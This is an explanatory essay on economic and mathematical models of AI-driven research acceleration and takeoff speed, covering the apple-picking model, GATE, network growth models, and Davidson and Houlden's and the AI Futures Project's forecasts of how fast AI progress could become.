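Tadepalli's model may be too pessimistic because it treats superhuman research judgement only as higher efficiency at one task. Even if AI became far better than any person at choosing research directions, the total would barely rise with σ below 1. In other forecasts, such judgement is a major source of acceleration.

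### Picking the low apples

The tasks in Tadepalli's model recur. There is always another experiment to run, so once AI can do a task, it keeps contributing. But each improvement, such as a faster way to run a calculation on a chip, can be found only once.

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach all of the apples, though slowly. An AI agent picks quickly but can reach only the low ones. If a share q of the apples is within the agent's reach, the share still on the tree is

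q e^(−bx − cy) + (1 − q) e^(−bx).

Here x is spending on people, y is spending on agents, and b and c are the rates at which people and agents find apples. Spending on agents lowers only the first term, so even unlimited spending on them leaves a fraction 1 − q of the apples that people have not picked.

Suppose that each $1 million a company spends on human research finds half of the remaining improvements. Suppose also that agents search five times as fast per dollar but can find only 40 per cent of the improvements, however much the company spends on them. The cheapest plan is to spend about $280,000 on agents, which finds 25 per cent of the improvements, and then switch to people. People alone would have needed about $415,000 to get that far, so the company saves about $130,000. After the switch, each further $1 million of human research still finds half of what remains.

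Running the same agent twice does not give twice the benefit, because the first run has already found the easy improvements. Each new generation of agents therefore produces a jump in progress, followed by a return to the old pace. In most other models, better AI makes every researcher more productive or adds researchers, and the faster pace lasts. Cunningham and Shetty estimate that in March 2026, agents could improve well-studied algorithms by as much as a professional could in a week to a month.

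Their evidence includes the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Since May 2024, 77 records have cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. AI systems helped with four of the recent records. Two of the AI contributions used standard programming techniques and saved about 1 per cent each. Muon, a training method that people developed during the contest, saved 21 per cent and has since spread to much larger models.

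The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work for two days on code that he had already tuned by hand. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that worked together, cutting training time by 11 per cent. Karpathy called the gains real but did not consider the work groundbreaking research.

The contrast with Muon is somewhat unfair, because many of the human records in the contest were also shallow. One came from changing a setting from 30 to 15, and another from updating a software library. The examples also date from the spring of 2026 or earlier, and the model implies that later agents will reach higher. They are better evidence that easy improvements run out for a given agent than evidence of how high agents can eventually reach.

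Cunningham and Shetty also let the apples make the robot taller, since improvements to AI algorithms produce better agents. Agents pick everything within reach in each generation. Progress continues without people if the number of improvements just above the agents' current reach, multiplied by the extra reach each one brings, is greater than 1. The gains then keep growing for as long as improvements remain that dense. Below that threshold they die away, as with Yudkowsky's k. For progress to sustain itself, each doubling of the agents' time horizon has to produce improvements worth more than one doubling in the next generation.

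Nobody has measured how many improvements lie just out of reach, and Cunningham and Shetty call this version of the model a proof of concept. Tadepalli objects that they treat AI labour as abundant, which removes efficiency from the problem. They would object to models like his that a single number for the level of technology doesn't show whether people have found only the easy improvements or an even share of easy and hard ones. Both objections have merit, because research includes recurring work as well as improvements that can be found only once. How long AI's help lasts depends on the mix of the two and on how often human discoveries such as Muon put new improvements within reach of agents. The simple model leaves out the effect of such discoveries.

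### Growth spurts

AI can also run into limits when it improves some algorithms and not others. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system with two necessary parts whose compute costs add up:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂.

Overall efficiency, A, depends on the efficiency of two parts, and AI helps to improve only that of the second, A₂. If each part initially accounts for half the cost, making the second ten times as efficient raises A by a factor of 1.8. Making it infinitely efficient would only double A.

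The feedback loop weakens along the way. Let w be the second part's share of the total cost, which is also the elasticity of A to A₂. As that part gets cheaper, w falls, so each further improvement adds less to overall efficiency and does less to make the AI a better researcher. With A₁ fixed, overall efficiency accelerates only if

(elasticity of dA₂/dt to A₂) + w × (elasticity of dA₂/dt to capability) × (elasticity of capability to A) − (1 − w) > 1.

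Suppose the first elasticity is 0.3 and the other two multiply to 1.2. If AI could improve the whole system, w would stay at 1 and the total would be 1.5, enough for self-sustaining acceleration. If the part AI can improve initially accounts for 90 per cent of the cost, the total starts at about 1.3, so growth still speeds up at first. But the total falls to 1 once overall efficiency has risen 2.3-fold, when the growth rate is about 16 per cent higher than at the start. By the time efficiency has risen eightfold, the growth rate has dropped to about a fifth of its initial value, and efficiency can never rise more than tenfold.

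Someone who measured the feedback loop at the start of this spurt would find a total above 1 and might wrongly predict an explosion. To avoid this mistake, they would need to know which algorithms AI was improving and what share of the cost still came from those algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where improvements are cheap to check, as in making trained models run faster or finding better prompts, and less with new model designs, which are expensive to test. A spurt could last longer if people improved the algorithms that AI couldn't yet work on, or if AI learned to improve them.

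Overall progress might look smooth even if it consisted of many such spurts, because companies release new models often and improve many algorithms at once. The pattern would be easier to see in a single piece of code. If the same agent, running for longer, stops finding improvements while people continue to find them, it has already found the ones it can.

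## Feedback through investment and the wider economy

The models of the software loop keep the number of chips constant. In practice, companies sell access to their AI models, spend the income on chips, data and staff, and use these to build better ones. This second loop runs through the wider economy, and it could speed up AI progress even if better algorithms alone could not.

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77 per cent in a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Sales of AI are much smaller. OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year, according to the Business Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (August 2026). Anthropic's was running at more than $65 billion a year by the end of July,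 according to Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (August 2026). Together, that is about a seventh of what the other four companies plan to spend. Most of the money for chips therefore still comes from investors and from older businesses, such as advertising. Hopes of future income can sustain this feedback loop for a while, but a loss of confidence could cut off the supply of new chips while the models were still improving.

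### Why chips take longer than code

Cunningham and colleagues leave the economic loops out of their main calibration, partly because they expect them to be slower than the software loop. A better algorithm can run on every existing chip as soon as a company installs it, whereas a better chip design helps only as new chips arrive. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and the world economy, includes this difference and cites an estimate that a chip factory takes 1.6 to 2.2 years to go from construction to production. A frontier training run takes about three months, so the software loop could complete six to nine cycles in the time it takes to bring one factory into production. The stock of chips also loses around 30 per cent of its value to wear and obsolescence each year, and companies have to replace that before the stock can grow.

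Money buys fewer chips when everyone wants them at once. In *GATE*, the cost of each new unit of compute, as a multiple of its normal price, is

[(1 + x)^χ − 1]/(χx).

Here χ, which is above 2, sets how steeply costs rise. If the industry needs a year to adjust comfortably, x is the compute added in a year as a share of the existing stock. With χ = 3, adding 10 per cent to the stock in a year raises the unit cost by 10 per cent. Doubling the stock multiplies the unit cost by 2.3, and quadrupling the stock multiplies it by 7.

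The slower loop avoids two of the main problems that could stall the software loop, because new chips relieve the shortage of experiments and allow the larger training runs that many past algorithmic gains needed.

### Research sectors that feed one another

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, treat the economy as a network of research sectors. Progress in one sector makes research in the others more productive, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. They ask when these feedbacks together outweigh the diminishing returns within each sector.

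With several technologies, the strengths of the feedbacks form a matrix. Each entry gives the percentage change in one sector's flow of improvements when technology in that sector or another improves by 1 per cent. Growth is explosive, meaning faster than exponential, if the matrix's largest eigenvalue is above 1. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a particular mix of inputs without changing its proportions. With only one sector, the matrix's single entry is the growth exponent p, and the condition is p > 1.

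An example with two sectors uses figures from earlier sections. Let A be software efficiency and H be hardware efficiency, the compute that a dollar buys. Both follow the Jones law with λ = 0.5. Software has r = 0.83, the estimate for computer chess, so β is 0.6. Hardware has r = 5, as in Moore's law, so β is 0.1. AI does all of the software research and 5 per cent of the hardware research. Spending on chips is constant, so AI research labour rises in proportion to A × H. Tasks combine with σ = 1, which means that if AI does 5 per cent of the tasks, 1 per cent more AI labour raises research effort by 0.05 per cent. The matrix is then:

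| | From 1% more software efficiency | From 1% more hardware efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the flow of software improvements | 0.90% | 0.50% |
| Change in the flow of hardware improvements | 0.025% | 0.925% |

The top left entry is 1 − β + λ, or 1 − 0.6 + 0.5. The bottom right entry is 1 − 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.05.

Each sector would slow down on its own, because 0.90 and 0.925 are both below 1. If software efficiency grows by 10 per cent a year, sustaining that rate requires hardware efficiency to grow by 2 per cent a year, since 0.90 × 10 + 0.50 × 2 = 10. Software growth of 10 per cent is enough to sustain hardware growth of 3.3 per cent, which is more than the 2 per cent required, so both speed up. The largest eigenvalue is 1.025. If AI did only 2 per cent of the hardware research, software growth of 10 per cent would sustain hardware growth of just 1.1 per cent, the largest eigenvalue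 would be 0.976, and both would slow down.

In this simple case, the eigenvalue is above 1 exactly when

(AI's share of software research × software's r) + (AI's share of hardware research × hardware's r) > 1.

With the numbers above, the sum is 0.83 + 0.25 = 1.08. The software loop alone falls 0.17 short of 1, and a small amount of hardware automation makes up the difference.

The economic loop adds a third term. If companies spend a constant share of output on chips, 1 per cent more output buys 1 per cent more chips, so the returns to this investment are 1. The third term therefore equals the share of tasks that AI does in producing ordinary goods and services. If that share is also 5 per cent, the sum rises to 1.13.

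### The calibration and what it assumes

Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. They assumed, rather than forecast, a starting point at which AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the tasks in other sectors. The model reaches a singularity within six years of that point.

*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a World Commerce Review column on the same work, reports that automating 13 per cent of tasks is enough for explosive growth, and 8 per cent is enough to double the economy's long-run growth rate. Automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating one in final goods production. In the two-sector example, this ratio equals hardware's r, which was 5.

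The feedback explains why growth doubles at 8 per cent but becomes explosive at 13 per cent. If a share x of every improvement comes back as further improvement, the total effect is 1 + x + x² + …, or 1/(1 − x). This is 2 when x is 0.5, 10 when x is 0.9, and infinite when x reaches 1. Growth statistics would therefore give little warning until automation was close to the threshold.

These thresholds are low partly because the calculation sets σ at 1, which rules out weak links. With σ below 1, further progress in the automated tasks would matter less and less, which World Commerce Review calls "endogenous dampening". Davidson and colleagues find that their result holds despite bottlenecks if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. Tadepalli's second condition is a similar requirement for the software loop.

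The result also depends heavily on hardware, whose r of 5 may be too high for research labour alone. If hardware's r were 1, the three terms would add up to only 0.83 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.93, and growth would fade.

The speed of the explosion is in doubt even if the threshold is right. The Jones law sets no limit on how many researchers can usefully work in parallel. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this assumption implausible but still predicts that automated research will produce a technological explosion, so its objection applies mainly to the six-year figure.

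### Three channels in one condition

Cunningham and colleagues apply the same eigenvalue condition to their own model and reduce it to a sum of three channels. Six elasticities enter the sum:

- a, of the flow of algorithmic improvements to efficiency
- c, of that flow to AI capability
- e, of that flow to experimental and inference compute together
- m, of capability to efficiency
- t, of capability to training compute and data together
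- y, of economic output to capability

Progress in efficiency accelerates on its own if

cm/(1 − a) + yt + yme/(1 − a) > 1.

The first term is the software loop. The second is the loop in which better AI raises output, which pays for training compute and data that improve AI. In the third, output pays for the compute that researchers use to develop better algorithms. If AI capability has no effect on output, y is zero and only the software loop remains.

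The earlier example had a = 0.3, c = 0.2 and m = 2, which makes the first term 0.57. Suppose that t is also 2, because more training compute helps as much as better efficiency, and that e is 0.5. The total is then 0.57 + 3.43y, which passes 1 when y is 0.125. So if 1 per cent more capability raises output by more than an eighth of a per cent, the economic loops raise the total above 1, which the software loop cannot do alone. With y at 0.05, the total is 0.74, and with y at 0.2, it is 1.26.

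The second term doesn't include algorithmic research. If it alone were above 1, which in this example requires y to be above 0.5, AI progress would accelerate just because a richer economy bought more chips and produced more data.

Output can mean either GDP or one AI company's revenue, and the choice matters. A company's revenue may respond strongly to a better model because the model wins customers from rivals. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this is already happening. But the rivals may lose that revenue, and if all the companies bid for the same chips, prices rise. Estimating y from one company's accounts would therefore exaggerate the loop for the industry. The condition also assumes that investment rises one for one with output. It requires five elasticities that the software loop does not, and there are few data on any of them except the effect of training compute.

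### GATE, from dollars to output

*GATE* turns the loop into a simulation with three parts, and users can change its assumptions online. The first part converts money into effective compute. Spending on research raises hardware and software efficiency according to the Jones law, and buying chips adds to the stock at the rising costs described above. Growth in efficiency slows as efficiency nears a ceiling. When software efficiency has gained half of its possible orders of magnitude, it grows half as fast as it otherwise would. Heat limits the world's total compute to about 2 × 10³⁸ operations a year, a figure based on 1 per cent of the solar energy reaching Earth.

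The second part converts effective compute into automated work. AI can do a share f of all tasks, and f rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the compute X behind the largest model:

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × log(X/X_start)/log(X_full/X_start).

X_start is the value of X at which automation begins to rise above its present level, f₀, and X_full is the value at which AI can do every task. If f₀ is 10 per cent and the two values are a millionfold apart, each tenfold increase in X automates another 15 per cent of tasks. The idea of measuring this gap comes from Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model. More inference can raise a model's capability somewhat. In one of *GATE*'s examples, 100 times as much inference has the same effect as 10 times as much training. The number of "digital workers" on each task is the compute left over for running models divided by the amount that task needs.

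The third part is the production of goods:

Y = B × W^(1−a−b) × K^a × F^b.

Y is output, K is ordinary capital, F is land and other inputs in fixed supply, and B is a fixed level of productivity. The exponents a and b are the weights on K and F. W combines the work that people and AI do on all tasks, with σ below 1. A hypothetical planner divides output among consumption, chips, research and ordinary capital to give households the best consumption over time.

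Suppose AI does half the tasks in unlimited quantity, σ is 0.5 and W has an exponent of 0.6. If all the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, W quadruples, and output rises 2.3-fold with the same capital. If none of them can move, W only doubles, and output rises 1.5-fold. *GATE* allows only these two extremes, though it reports that the choice usually makes a modest difference to the path of growth.

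In *GATE*, investment can produce more of the economy's labour as AI does more of the work. Once AI can do everything, doubling compute and capital roughly doubles output, and growth settles towards a steady exponential instead of continuing to accelerate. This is partly because the model holds B constant. AI improves chips and algorithms but does no research for the rest of the economy. Epoch AI left out that research because it would often produce hyperbolic growth, and a planner cannot easily choose between paths that all lead to infinite consumption.

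Fixed productivity makes the simulated growth too slow, but other simplifications make it too fast. Data never runs short in the model, and its planner counts all of the benefits of research, whereas a company captures only part of them. An optional setting reduces the planner's research to account for this difference. The model also treats physical and mental work alike, though AI has progressed more slowly in physical work. It has no competing companies, prices or wages that economists could check against real ones.

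Users can make the planner unsure how far automation will go, but in the simulation, automation always ends up reaching 100 per cent. *GATE* is therefore useful for studying how investment and growth would respond if AI could eventually do all work, but it provides no evidence on whether AI will be able to do so.

### The case for explosive economic growth

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu asked in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) whether AI could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now, or roughly 30 per cent a year. Their central argument concerns returns to scale. If an economy doubles its capital but not its workforce, output rises by only about 27 per cent, assuming capital has a weight of 0.35. If AI can replace workers, the economy can double its labour too, which would double output even without new ideas. The larger workforce also produces more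 ideas, so output more than doubles. This is the condition for hyperbolic growth. The same mechanism linked people, ideas and food in the population models, with births in place of investment.

They add that the AI workforce could grow very quickly, and that automating many tasks within a short time would cause a large jump in output. After considering nine counterarguments, including regulation and production bottlenecks, they call explosive growth plausible but think high confidence in it is unwarranted.

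*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) puts many such models into a common framework, which separates AI that helps produce goods from AI that helps produce knowledge. The first kind lets capital copy itself, which can raise growth to a higher but steady rate, as in *GATE*. The second kind lets capital improve itself, and this is what usually makes growth accelerate.

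All of this follows from the assumptions, most importantly that AI can replace people in nearly every task. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) describes Erdil and Besiroglu's paper and an earlier report by Davidson as useful thought experiments but limited in method.

### Looking for signs in the statistics

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus reasoned that rapid progress in computing leads to explosive growth only if information can replace other inputs easily enough. If it can, a growing share of spending should go to information goods, capital should take a growing share of income, and growth in productivity and wages should accelerate. He ran seven tests of such predictions on mostly American data, and five were negative. The two positive tests concerned capital's share of income and information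 technology's share of capital, but both were changing so slowly that a singularity would still be about a century away.

The tests are a good check on the claim that an explosion was already building before 2020. They are less informative about AI that can do research or office work, because their data come from a time when computers could do little of either. If growth responds to automation as 1/(1 − x), the signs Nordhaus looked for would also stay weak until late in the process. A doubling of long-run growth would still be hard to miss after some years. Its absence so far suggests that automation has not reached the 8 per cent in the network model, that its effects have not yet appeared, or that the model overstates them.

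Charles Jones, who expects slow gains because of weak links, agrees with the defenders of explosive growth about much of the mathematics. They disagree about how long the last essential tasks will take to automate. Because the economy has many more kinds of task than AI research does, AI could quite possibly progress rapidly for a period while the economy grows modestly. The economic loop would then be weak, because y would be small.

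### Running out of GDP

Basil Halperin, one of the economists behind the network model, has pointed out that investment in AI can't grow faster than the economy forever, because it would eventually take up all of GDP. The four companies' planned $725 billion is about 0.6 per cent of world output, which is roughly $120 trillion. If that spending kept growing by 77 per cent a year while output stayed the same, it would match all the world's present investment, about a quarter of output, in six and a half years and exceed total output in nine.

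Spending would have to slow well before then, since people also need houses, roads and power stations. Once AI's share of the economy stopped rising, investment in AI could grow only as fast as the economy did. At ordinary economic growth rates, most of the growth in compute from larger budgets would end, though cheaper chips would still add some growth. Cunningham and colleagues also expect that power, capital or economic growth may eventually limit compute.

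The limit on growth in chip spending rises if AI makes the economy grow faster. An economy that grew by 30 per cent a year could increase its spending on chips by 30 per cent a year without devoting a larger share to them. Today that share is rising, which can speed up AI progress for several years even if the economic loop cannot sustain itself. The loop can sustain itself only if AI raises output by enough, and soon enough, to pay for the next round of chips after the share has stopped rising.

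## How fast and how large a takeoff would be

A takeoff has a start, a speed and a size, and a forecast of one is little help in predicting the others. AI could automate all AI research in 2028 and then improve slowly for decades, or do so in 2045 and reach the limits of software within a year. The size is the total improvement by the time progress fades, so halving every doubling time would make the takeoff twice as fast but no larger.

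### Three definitions, one trajectory

Writers also measure speed in different ways. *Takeoff speeds* (2018), by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Otherwise, takeoff is fast. Even a slow takeoff would be much faster than growth of 3 per cent a year, at which output takes about 23 years to double.

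In 2023, Tom Davidson measured takeoff speed by the time from AI that can do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them. He and Tom Houlden later measured it by how many years of AI progress, at the recent pace, would happen in one year.

These definitions can disagree about the same events. The figures below are invented:

| Year | Cognitive tasks AI can do | Effective compute | World output |
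|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1 | 100 |
| 1 | 40% | 10 | 103 |
| 2 | 70% | 100 | 107 |
| 3 | 100% | 1,000 | 113 |
| 4 | 100% | 1 million | 130 |
| 5 | 100% | 10 million | 165 |
| 6 | 100% | 30 million | 225 |
| 7 | 100% | 50 million | 460 |

This takeoff lasts three years by Davidson's 2023 definition. If effective compute had been growing tenfold a year, year 4 contains three years of progress at that rate. Christiano would call the takeoff slow, because output doubles between years 2 and 6, before the one-year doubling in year 7. But if output had stayed at 130 until year 6 and then doubled, he would call it fast, even with the same AI. His definition depends on how quickly factories, robots and regulators let the economy use what AI can do.

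### Davidson's model of 2023

Davidson's compute-centric model was the first full simulation of a takeoff. It tracks spending on AI, the efficiency of chips and software, and the share of tasks that AI has taken over. Its scale depends on the effective compute needed to train AI that can do every cognitive task, and on the gap between that amount and the compute needed for AI that can do 20 per cent of tasks. Davidson based the first figure on estimates of the computation in a human brain.

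As effective compute grows, AI takes over more tasks in software and hardware research. This raises research effort, which improves efficiency according to a version of the Jones law, and so raises effective compute again. A 10,000-fold gap in effective compute would take 8.4 years to cross if effective compute grew threefold a year, and four years if it grew tenfold. Feedback from automation shortens both times.

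Davidson's central estimate for the crossing was about three years. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which describes a later simulation, his settings put AI that can do every cognitive task in 2040. Compute and algorithms have improved faster than he assumed, and with newer data his model gives median dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Faster growth in these inputs also shortens the crossing, so his method would probably now give less than three years. The estimate of the compute required is based on the brain and is still a guess, and the AI Futures Project now prefers to extrapolate from benchmarks.

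### Davidson and Houlden's four steps

Davidson and Houlden's simulation, which Forethought published in August 2025, begins when AI takes over all AI research. They define this as replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast. Compute stays constant from then on, and only software improves.

The simulation sets σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and experimental compute, at 1 and gives the two inputs equal weight. With compute fixed, this halves the effective values of the returns to research and the duplication parameter, to r′ = r/2 and λ′ = λ/2. Progress accelerates if r′ is above 1. The median values are r′ = 1.2 and λ′ = 0.3, so the 1.2 quoted earlier already accounts for fixed compute.

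The whole calculation has four steps:

1. Divide software's recent doubling time, three months, by the initial speed-up from full automation. A speed-up of 8 makes the first doubling take 11 days.
2. Double the level of software and add the doubling time to the clock.
3. Multiply the doubling time by 2^(λ′(1/r′ − 1)).
4. Lower r′ by a fixed amount, chosen so that it reaches zero at the limits of software, and go back to step 2.

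At the median, the limits are 11 years of recent AI progress away. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software, so reaching them through software alone takes 22 years' worth of software progress, or 88 doublings. With these values, the doubling time falls from 11 days to about 9 over the first 15 doublings. By then, less than five months have passed and r′ has dropped below 1, so progress starts to slow. Software doubles about 35 times in the first year, which is almost nine years' worth of software progress and a little over four years' worth of overall AI progress.

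The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the 88 doublings:

| Input changed | Doublings in the first year | Years of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| None (medians) | 35 | 4.4 |
| Initial speed-up of 2 | 9 | 1.1 |
| Initial speed-up of 32 | 53 | 6.6 |
| r′ of 0.6 | 12 | 1.5 |
| r′ of 2.4 | 82 | 10 |

With an initial speed-up of 2, progress is barely faster than before, because software first has to make up for compute that has stopped growing. At the other extreme, with an r′ of 2.4, software progress uses up nearly all the room for improvement within a year.

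### Where the inputs come from

The estimate of the initial speed-up is based largely on asking five AI researchers how much faster AI progress would be with the automated workforce. Their answers ranged from 2 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5. Davidson and Houlden double this to 10 for software alone. When the researchers estimated each source of the speed-up separately, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, the equivalent figure was 28.

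The production function gives a 15-fold increase in pace. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace by 30^0.3, or 2.8, and having them think 30 times as fast multiplies it by 30^0.5, or 5.5. The second exponent is larger because faster thinking causes no duplicated work. Davidson and Houlden settle on a range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8. They chose a lower figure than most of these methods give partly because weaker AI would already have found the easiest improvements.

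To estimate r′, they start from the estimate of 1.4 for image recognition and adjust it much as Eth and Davidson did. Gains in capability and improvements made after pretraining raise it to 4, and fixed hardware lowers it to 1.7. They lower it again because returns should worsen before full automation arrives, which gives a final estimate of 1.2 with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. The adjustments are large, and several are guesses. The range for λ′ is 0.15 to 0.6.

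The estimated distance to the limits of efficiency has the weakest support. Davidson and Houlden suppose that training the first fully automated researcher takes 10²⁸ operations, compared with about 10²⁴ for a human lifetime of learning. Matching the brain's efficiency would therefore be a 10,000-fold improvement, which they widen to a range of 100 to a million. They then estimate how much more efficient than the brain learning could become. A brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses but receives only about 10⁹ data points in 30 years, at one a second, so more data alone might make learning 10 to 100,000 times as efficient. Better data might add a factor of 3 to 300, and a better learning algorithm 3 to 30. Altogether, they put the limits at 10⁶ to 10¹⁶ times the efficiency of the first fully automated researcher, which would take 6 to 16 years to reach if efficiency grew tenfold a year.

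### The probabilities, and an objection to them

Davidson and Houlden drew many sets of values from these ranges and ran the four steps on each:

| Progress at the recent pace | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

They advise readers to trust at most the first digit. Three years of progress corresponds to a thousandfold rise in effective compute, and is about the time it took to get from GPT-2 to GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. The takeoff, however, would start from AI that already matches expert researchers.

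If developers must retrain each new model from scratch, none of these probabilities changes by more than two percentage points. Retraining dampens slowdowns as well as accelerations, because developers can allow longer training runs once progress slows. A second variant phases in automation over five years. The chance of fitting 3 years of progress into one year is then 59 per cent, and the chance of fitting in 10 years rises to 32 per cent. In that variant, Davidson and Houlden removed their allowance for improvements made before full automation, so it starts with a higher r′ and more room to improve. Those changes outweighed the effect of the gradual start, which would have slowed the takeoff if the parameters had stayed the same.

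One critic objected that the simulation makes guesses look more precise than they are. The paper uses a growth model from economics and thousands of random draws, but many of its inputs are what a few people thought plausible. The critic asked why, if a better learning algorithm could help by a factor of 3 to 30, it couldn't help by a factor of 300 or 3 million, since known physical limits hardly constrain the answer. The critic also said casual readers would take the paper's formality as evidence.

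Davidson replied that the model is only four lines long, and that the paper is long because it estimates each input from several angles. He argued that leaving out the simulation would have made the reasoning harder to check, and that others can now enter their own values. But he agreed that the limits of software are especially speculative and that his range understates the uncertainty about them. He also dropped the word "exactly" from a description of the paper as showing exactly how big the explosion would be.

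The reply is convincing about the method but concedes much of the objection to the numbers. Davidson reran the simulation with the top of the range for improvement over the brain raised from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁶. The chance of 3 years of progress in one year hardly changed, but the chance of 10 years of progress in one rose by about ten percentage points. The first estimate (57 per cent) therefore depends mainly on the initial speed-up and r′, for which there is at least some evidence, while the second (18 per cent) depends much more on the guess about limits.

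### Coding first, then judgement

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described a takeoff from fully automated coding to superintelligence within 2027 (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). In December 2025 the group replaced the calculations behind the scenario with a simulation that covers the periods before and after full automation.

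The simulation has three stages. The first ends with an automated coder, an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. The original version estimates when this will arrive by extrapolating METR's time horizon to a length the forecaster thinks is sufficient, while accounting for changes in compute, staff and AI's own contribution to research.

The second stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher, which makes all human researchers obsolete. Reaching it requires research taste, the skill of choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. In the third stage, automated researchers improve AI until it reaches superintelligence. The AI Futures Project defines superintelligence as AI that is ahead of the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, by twice as much as they are ahead of the median professional.

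Automated coding speeds up the second stage because a company can set up experiments faster. This benefit shrinks as compute becomes the limit on experiments. Better research taste continues to help because it raises the value of each experiment the company has the compute to run. The resulting discoveries raise software efficiency and therefore effective compute, and higher effective compute improves taste further.

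If this loop is strong enough, each doubling of research speed takes less time than the last, even without more chips or better coding. The group calls this a taste-only singularity. It occurs if each doubling of effective compute improves taste by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. It occurs in 38 per cent of simulations by Eli Lifland, a co-author, but not with his median settings, under which each doubling takes 20 per cent longer than the last.

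With Lifland's settings, the step from automated coder to superintelligence takes less than a year in 26 per cent of simulations and less than three years in 43 per cent. Lifland's own forecasts are higher, at 30 and 60 per cent, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip research, chip production and the wider economy.

The forecast depends heavily on how fast research taste improves. Lifland explained in a reply on the AI Futures Project's blog that Kokotajlo sets the rate at 3.0, while his own value was 2.1. With 2.1 in Kokotajlo's version, the step from coder to superintelligence takes 1.75 years instead of 1. In August 2026, Lifland raised his value to 2.3 after seeing early results from a new test of research taste.

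### A moving start date

The predicted start of takeoff has changed much more than its predicted speed. With median settings, the calculations behind *AI 2027* predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new model predicted one in December 2031. About two of those five years came from lowering the estimate of how much AI contributes to research before coding is fully automated. The older model had left out diminishing returns to software research, among other things.

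The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved forecasts earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, largely because METR's time horizon was growing faster than they had expected.

Much of the remaining gap between Kokotajlo and Lifland came from the time horizon they thought an automated coder would need at 80 per cent reliability. Kokotajlo put it at 1 year of human work and Lifland at 125 years. The seven doublings between these estimates would take about 31 months if Lifland's doubling time of 4.5 months stayed constant. In the model, the longer requirement delays the coder by only 14 months because horizon growth accelerates.

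The rate of that acceleration is in dispute. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing the parameter for how much easier each successive doubling of the time horizon gets could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

Partly for this reason, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways to date the automated coder. One extrapolates revenue. The other, which they prefer, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2 in August 2026, the doubling time of uplift minus 1 at five months, and the uplift for an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus 1 then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder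 would arrive in about May 2028.

The three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that their existing views may have unconsciously influenced those choices. The August version simulates the training of each new leading model, which makes takeoff somewhat slower. From August onwards, the forecasts assume that companies go as fast as technically feasible.

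The largest revision came on 10 November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect a superhuman AI researcher at some point in 2027, if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of one before 2029 at only 50 per cent.

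Others doubt this date. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance that such a researcher will exist in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the tasks AI handles inside OpenAI and Google are much shorter than such forecasts imply.

### Why the answers differ

Comparing how long each doubling takes relative to the last shows where the models disagree about speed. In Davidson and Houlden's equations, each doubling of research speed initially takes 2^(1/r′ − 1) times as long as the last, or 89 per cent as long for r′ = 1.2. The AI Futures Project reports the equivalent ratio for its own models.

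| Forecast | Start and end of takeoff | Each doubling of research speed, relative to the last | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's 2023 model | 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | Not comparable | About 3 years |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Automated coding to superintelligence | About 70% | Within 2027 |
| Forethought, August 2025 | Full automation to the limits of software | 89% at first | 57% chance of 3 years' progress in one |
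| AI Futures Project, December 2025, Lifland's settings | Automated coder to superintelligence | 120% | 26% chance of under 1 year, 43% of under 3 |

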